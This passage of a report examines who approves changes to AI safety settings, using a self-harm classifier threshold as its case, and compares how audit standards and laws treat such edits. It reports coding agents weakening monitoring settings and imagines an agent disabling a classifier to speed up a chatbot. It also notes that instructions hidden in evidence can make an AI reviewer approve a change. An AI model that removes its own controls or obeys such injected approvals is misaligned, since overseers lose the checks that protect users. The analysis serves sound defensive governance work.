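The case for AI review is strongest where human review is weakest, as with low-risk settings, where the realistic alternative may be an engineer who clicks Approve without reading. He and Yu's panels typically took between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk, and an AI reviewer doesn't get bored after dozens of requests. In Anthropic's own test, a newer model found a bug that staff reviews had missed.

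One objection to AI reviewers is that an author can hide an instruction to approve the change in the proposed prompt or the evidence attached to it. People can be persuaded too, but an instruction that works on one copy of a model will probably work on all of them.

If one engineer can edit an AI reviewer's instructions or choose its model, that engineer controls every approval it gives. A team that replaces a human reviewer with an AI therefore still needs a second person to approve changes to the AI's settings.

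Deciding which changes are low-risk is also hard. He and Yu score each change by how many resources it affects and with what privileges, whether anyone can undo it, and how sensitive the data is. These measures are sensible for deleting a database, but the pharmacy's move from 0.5 to 0.8 changes one number, needs no special privileges in a careless set-up, and takes seconds to reverse. It would probably score near the bottom and go to the smallest panel, of two reviewers, although it lets through 300 more harmful requests.

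AI review can reasonably replace human review when a fixed rule, agreed beforehand, classifies the change as safe. For example, the rule could cover tightening a filter within its tested range, since the main downside is extra false refusals and people can review a random sample of such changes each week. A change that loosens a filter against serious harm should still need a human reviewer, with the AI reviewer as an additional check.

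### Settings that an agent shouldn't be able to write

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents doing coding work had weakened monitoring settings. An agent that can edit its own controls can remove them while doing an ordinary task. For example, if the pharmacy asks an agent to make its chatbot faster, and the agent finds that the output classifier causes half the delay, it could complete the task by turning the classifier off.

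An agent can propose edits to any of the following, but a person should have to approve them and a separate program should apply them:

- the gate's rules, the repository's branch protection and the list of approvers
- the instructions and model choice of any AI reviewer
- monitoring settings, alerts and logs
- classifier thresholds and exemptions, especially those that apply to the agent itself
- the emergency path, and the credentials that open it.

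Jing kept the gate, its rules and the log outside the agent's write access, and the tests show why this separation needs checking in practice. With the sandbox off, two attack commands reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file. A check that Jing had set up detected the loss. Josh Epstein of the software company Coder likewise argued for controls in a layer that agents can't touch, at AWS's annual conference in December (Anthony, 2026, *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says*). Epstein has a commercial interest because Coder sells software for this kind of work, but the advice is sound.

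None of these limits hold if the agent runs under an engineer's account, as Kiro in effect did, because the agent can then change any threshold the engineer can. The agent needs its own account, with permissions for its task, and the settings above should block that account even when an administrator started the agent.

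## What auditors and laws require of one threshold change

A company that adopts every control described so far can later drop them all unless a law, a contract or an auditor holds it to them. Suppose the hypothetical pharmacy rents its chatbot's model and self-harm classifier from a large AI provider. One of the provider's engineers raises the classifier's default threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 for every customer, a colleague approves the edit, and a program deploys it the same day. With the figures used earlier, the classifier now lets through 300 more of every 1,000 harmful requests.

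Accounting law, private audit standards, government codes and a few new AI laws are all relevant to a change in a classifier's threshold. Many of them require a company to approve and record changes, but few specify whether threshold changes count, so the company often decides.

### Rules that protect investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, in every quarterly and annual report, that they have evaluated the company's controls. Section 404 requires management to report each year on whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion.

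To form that opinion, auditors test the software that produces the accounts, checking who can change the billing program and whether someone other than the author approved each change. If one engineer could change the price of a request without anyone else's approval, the auditors would report a weakness. The self-harm threshold isn't used to produce the accounts, so it normally falls outside the audit, even if the provider bills only for requests it answers. Based on the earlier figures, the looser threshold would raise billable requests by about 2%. The auditors would check whether the system counted those requests correctly, but not whether it should have answered them.

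Section 302 covers slightly more, because executives also certify the procedures that bring important information to them in time for the company's filings. If the looser threshold led to lawsuits large enough to matter to investors, the executives would have to know about the lawsuits and disclose them, but by then the threshold would probably have been live for months.

The act now binds Anthropic, whose shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The SEC, which regulates American share markets, normally lets a newly listed company wait until its second annual report before applying section 404, so Anthropic's first assessment of its controls should cover 2027 and appear in early 2028. Anthropic did not tick the box for "emerging growth company" in its *Form S-1*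 (2026), the document it filed for the listing. That status would have excused it from the outside auditor's opinion for several years.

OpenAI still appears to be private. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted draft listing papers and that a listing might take a while, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) names SpaceX as xAI's owner, and SpaceX has been listed since June, so the act also covers xAI. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have had to comply for years.

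Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company wrote little in the filing about risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Sarbanes-Oxley is likewise designed to protect people who buy shares, not the customer asking about sleeping tablets.

### Audits whose scope the company sets

Businesses that buy online services often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed the SOC 2 examination for service companies, and no law requires it. An accountant compares the company's controls with a list of criteria. Under one of the CC6 criteria, which cover access, companies should consider least privilege and segregation of duties when they grant permissions. Criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, test, approve and document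 changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. On a plain reading, that includes changes to a classifier's threshold.

However, the company writes both the controls and the description of the system that the accountant examines. If it describes its servers and customer database but treats thresholds as product settings, the accountant has no reason to look at the thresholds. Security is the only compulsory category, and the company chooses which others to include. Many companies leave out "processing integrity", which covers whether a system does its job completely and accurately and is the category most relevant to whether a filter works.

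An accountant can easily miss a threshold change even when it is in scope. If the provider made 2,000 changes during the audit period and the accountant samples 25 at random, the threshold change has a 1.25% chance of being included. If engineers adjust thresholds through an admin page instead of the code repository, the change may not even be on the list the accountant samples from. The provider could fix this by creating a separate control for changes that loosen a safety filter. With a dozen such changes a year, a sample of three would give each one a 25% chance of being checked.

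ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside certifiers check companies against it. Four of the 93 controls in its 2022 edition fit Tuesday's change:

- Control 5.3 separates conflicting duties, such as writing and approving a change.
- Control 8.2 restricts and manages privileged access, including accounts that can edit live settings.
- Control 8.9, new in that edition, requires companies to document, monitor and review their configurations.
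- Control 8.32 puts changes through a change management procedure.

A company with all four controls in force would have much of what Google has, except the software that enforces it. But the company decides what the certified system covers, and it can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. For small organisations that find it hard to separate duties, the standard's companion guidance suggests monitoring, audit trails and supervision instead. That exception is reasonable for a start-up with four engineers, but a large AI provider does not need it.

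ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, so here it mainly addresses whether an authorised person changed the threshold in an authorised way. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the management of AI systems and comes closer to the customer's interests. It requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change.

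The company decides which changes are significant. Tuesday's engineer has to wait for a new assessment if the company counts every loosening of a self-harm filter as significant, but not if it counts only new models. The company can hold the certificate under either definition. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. A customer who cares about the filter should ask which definition a company uses, because the certificate alone doesn't show it.

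### Dual authorisation in the US government's catalogue

American federal agencies pick their security controls from a catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, which cloud companies that sell to them usually also have to follow. Under control AC-5, an agency identifies the duties it needs to separate and sets permissions to match. Under CM-3, it decides which changes need formal control, reviews each one for its effect on security and privacy, approves or rejects it, and keeps a record. CM-5 restricts who can make changes.

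CM-5 has an optional extra called dual authorisation, which is the closest any of these documents comes to the Air Force's two-person rule. Two qualified people must approve and implement a change, and both are accountable for it. NIST advises agencies to consider rotating the pairs to reduce the risk of collusion, and Schikora's bribery experiment suggests this is good advice.

NIST also publishes three standard selections from the catalogue, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. None of them includes dual authorisation for changes, so it applies only if an agency adds it. Even then, NIST expects both people involved only to be able to tell whether a change correctly implements what somebody approved. If the approval was for a threshold of 0.8 and the file contains 0.8, they have met that expectation, even if they think 0.8 is the wrong threshold.

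### Codes that name the system prompt

Most of these documents were written for ordinary software, but the UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) was written specifically for AI. It requires developers who adopt it to keep an audit trail that covers models, datasets and prompts. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) summarizes the advice on settings as "Log changes to system prompts or other configurations". According to National Law Review's *UK publishes AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide*, adoption is voluntary, but a business that signs up must follow the provisions marked as required.

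ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a European standard in December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, recommends "an audit log of changes to system prompts or other model configuration". In such documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The standard says that developers "should" keep the log and "can" show it to customers and users. The customer who asked for a change history on Azure's forum in January 2026 would therefore have had no claim to one under this standard either.

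Under a less obvious but firmer clause, developers and the companies that run AI systems "shall" repeat their risk management when someone adds or updates a setting, at any stage of the system's life. This is probably the plainest statement in this section's documents that a changed setting counts. However, the clause covers security risks, and ETSI's examples are attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data. Switching off a jailbreak detector would clearly create such a risk. Loosening a self-harm filter gives an attacker little, so a company could argue that Tuesday's change creates no security risk to assess.

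The standard also recommends that companies be able to restore a "known good state" and that they monitor their systems for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security. Both would help the pharmacy. The standard doesn't require a second approver anywhere.

### When a new number makes a new system

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and border control. An ordinary chatbot isn't one of them, so those duties normally don't cover Tuesday's change. If the provider sold the classifier to hospitals to detect suicidal patients, the classifier would probably be a medical device, and many medical devices count as high-risk.

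The same edit in hiring software shows how the rules work. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes work with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for AI hiring tools. In the type of tool it studies, software scores how well each applicant fits the job and sends a shortlist to a recruiter. If the maker raised the minimum score for the shortlist from 0.5 to 0.8, many applicants would no longer reach the recruiter.

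Article 17 requires the maker to have a written procedure for managing changes and a scheme that sets out who is responsible for what. Under Article 3, a change is a "substantial modification" if the maker didn't foresee it in its original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and risk management, or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the system. If the original assessment covered thresholds from 0.45 to 0.6, a move to 0.55 would not be a substantial modification. A move to 0.8 very likely would be, and Article 43 would then require a new assessment of the whole system. For hiring tools, the maker carries out that assessment itself.

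Article 43 has a similar allowance for systems that keep learning after release. If the maker documented in advance how such a system may change, those changes don't count as substantial. This resembles the tested range suggested earlier for weapons classifiers, and it rewards companies that think about their settings before launch. A company could abuse the allowance by documenting a range so wide that no edit falls outside it, but the original assessment would then have to show that the system is acceptable at both ends of that range.

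Article 12 requires high-risk systems to automatically record events, including those that help identify a substantial modification. A threshold change is an obvious candidate for such an event. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard for these logs, *prEN 18229-1*, has a clause on events of this kind.

The Act does contain one strict two-person rule. When a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, Article 14 forbids anyone to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The rule covers the decision about one person, but not the threshold that determines how many people the system wrongly flags.

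The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Punzi and colleagues also point out a problem for companies that build on someone else's model. The company that builds the hiring tool must meet the high-risk requirements, but it depends on the model's developer for much of the technical information. If the developer changed a filter in the model, the company could become responsible for a modified system without knowing about the change. Punzi and colleagues add that meeting the technical requirements is only a first level of conformity, because a company also needs procedures and governance that suit its sector.

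### Rules for the largest models in Europe

A separate part of the AI Act, Article 55, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, whatever people use them for. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belong to this class. Developers of models in this class must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test a model, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

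Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. For each model, a signatory writes a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It has to update the report if it has reason to think the explanation has been materially undermined. If the cause is the developer's deliberate change to the model it offers, it has to finish the update before releasing the change.

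This would be the strongest "before" rule in this section if it applied to filters, but whether it does is open to argument. The code's examples of deliberate changes mostly concern the model, such as further training or new tools. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers that draws mainly on the code, resolves this by listing material changes to a model's "configurations" among the triggers for a full new assessment. It also includes a full assessment at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions, and quotes the Commission's guidelines, which require developers to assess systemic risk continuously throughout a model's life. A developer that assessed its model in March and loosened the weapons filter in April without reassessing it would have difficulty showing that its assessment was continuous.

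The self-harm filter is a harder case. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health. A provider whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users might have to count suicide among them, but it could also argue that suicides are individual tragedies that belong under other laws. Either way, a death could bring the change to the Commission's attention, because the code gives a developer ten days to file a first report after it learns that its model may have contributed to someone's death.

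### American state laws and a voluntary accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks. The act therefore does not cover the self-harm threshold.

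The law covers a weapons filter only indirectly. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, and its framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It doesn't have to do anything when it changes the filter, unless the framework committed it to a particular setting or standard. A developer that wants freedom to adjust its filters therefore has a reason to write a vague framework.

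Another Californian law, SB 243, fits the case much better, although lawmakers wrote it for companion chatbots. Also in force since January 2026, it requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. From July 2027 they must report each year how many referrals they made. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it would not apply to the pharmacy, but it might apply to the provider's own consumer chatbot.

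A change like Tuesday's would probably show up in the annual count. On the earlier figures, blocked requests, each of which triggers a crisis message, fall from 2,900 to 800. A regulator would see the 72% drop and could ask why, but couldn't tell from the count alone how many of the lost referrals were for people who needed them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely but shortens the deadline for reporting serious incidents to 72 hours. It places the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which has experience with poorly guarded admin tools from investigating the 2020 Twitter hack. Like SB 53, the act covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't apply to the self-harm threshold.

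Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Audits of this type normally compare a developer with its own published framework, so a changed setting would matter only if the framework covered it. Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, approved private bodies would certify developers, who would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. The bill had not taken effect by November 2026. If a certificate still protected the provider after Tuesday's change, the provider would have little reason to test the new threshold. Such a scheme would need a rule on how far settings can move before the certificate lapses.

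On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Sarbanes-Oxley requires similar arrangements for financial accounts, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies can decide whether "internal controls" include classifier thresholds. If thresholds are included, an outside auditor could review Tuesday's threshold change, which almost no American law now provides for. Otherwise, the accord will mostly repeat what these companies' frameworks already cover.

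### A perfect record of a bad change

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors had come to inspect an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems were meant to control. An organisation could then produce good evidence of checking without doing its job any better.

Tuesday's change fits this description. It let 300 harmful requests through, but an auditor who only compared records with procedures would find its paperwork complete and record no fault. The same auditor would question the pharmacy's 3 AM exemption, which kept the crisis line available overnight, because nobody approved it beforehand.

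METR wrote its example to meet or exceed the requirements of the European code and SB 53, but states that it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer could therefore adopt all of it and comply with both while risks remain unacceptably high.

Still, process audits can catch changes like the one an employee made to Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone. That change would have had no approver, which is what auditors look for. Letting accountants decide whether 0.8 is a safe threshold for questions about suicide would be unwise, because they lack the knowledge and a provider could later use their sign-off to deflect blame.

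A better remedy is for the company to write more specific controls, because auditors under SOC 2 and the ISO standards check whether a company follows the controls it has written. If the control is "A second person approves each change", the auditor can only look for a name. The company could write that nobody may loosen a filter until the safety team has counted, on a labelled sample, the harmful requests that the new threshold would miss, and has recorded why that number is acceptable. The auditor can check for the count and the reason without any expertise in self-harm. Under this control, Tuesday's change would fail the audit if nobody had done the count.

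### The same change under each regime

| Regime | Does the self-harm threshold count? | Before the change | While it goes live | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Normally no | Nothing | Nothing | Disclosure if the consequences matter to investors |
| SOC 2 | If the company puts it in scope | Approval and testing | Limits on access | An accountant may sample the record |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | If the company puts it in scope | Approval under the company's procedure | Limits on privileged accounts | Configuration reviews and regular audits |
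| ISO/IEC 42001 | If the company calls it significant | New assessment of risks and effects on people | Event logs, if the company selects that control | Monitoring and regular audits |
| NIST SP 800-53 | If the agency puts it under change control | Review of security and privacy effects | Restricted access, plus two people if the agency chooses | Records kept |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Doubtful, though a jailbreak filter would | Assessment of security risks | Log entry for the change (recommended) | Monitoring (recommended) |
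| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | No for a chatbot, yes for a hiring tool's score | New assessment if the change is substantial | Automatic logs | Monitoring in use |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and code | Doubtful, though a weapons filter probably would | Updated risk report if the change undermines the old one | Continuous assessment | First report within ten days of learning of a death |
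| California SB 53 | No | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| California SB 243 | Yes, for companion chatbots | A published protocol | Crisis referrals must continue | Yearly count of referrals, from July 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably only if the developer's framework covers it | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Outside audit |
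| California SB 813 (not in effect) | Would depend on the certifying body | Certification | Would depend on the certifying body | Possible defence in lawsuits |
| White House accord | Each company decides | Internal controls | Internal controls | External auditor and board committee |
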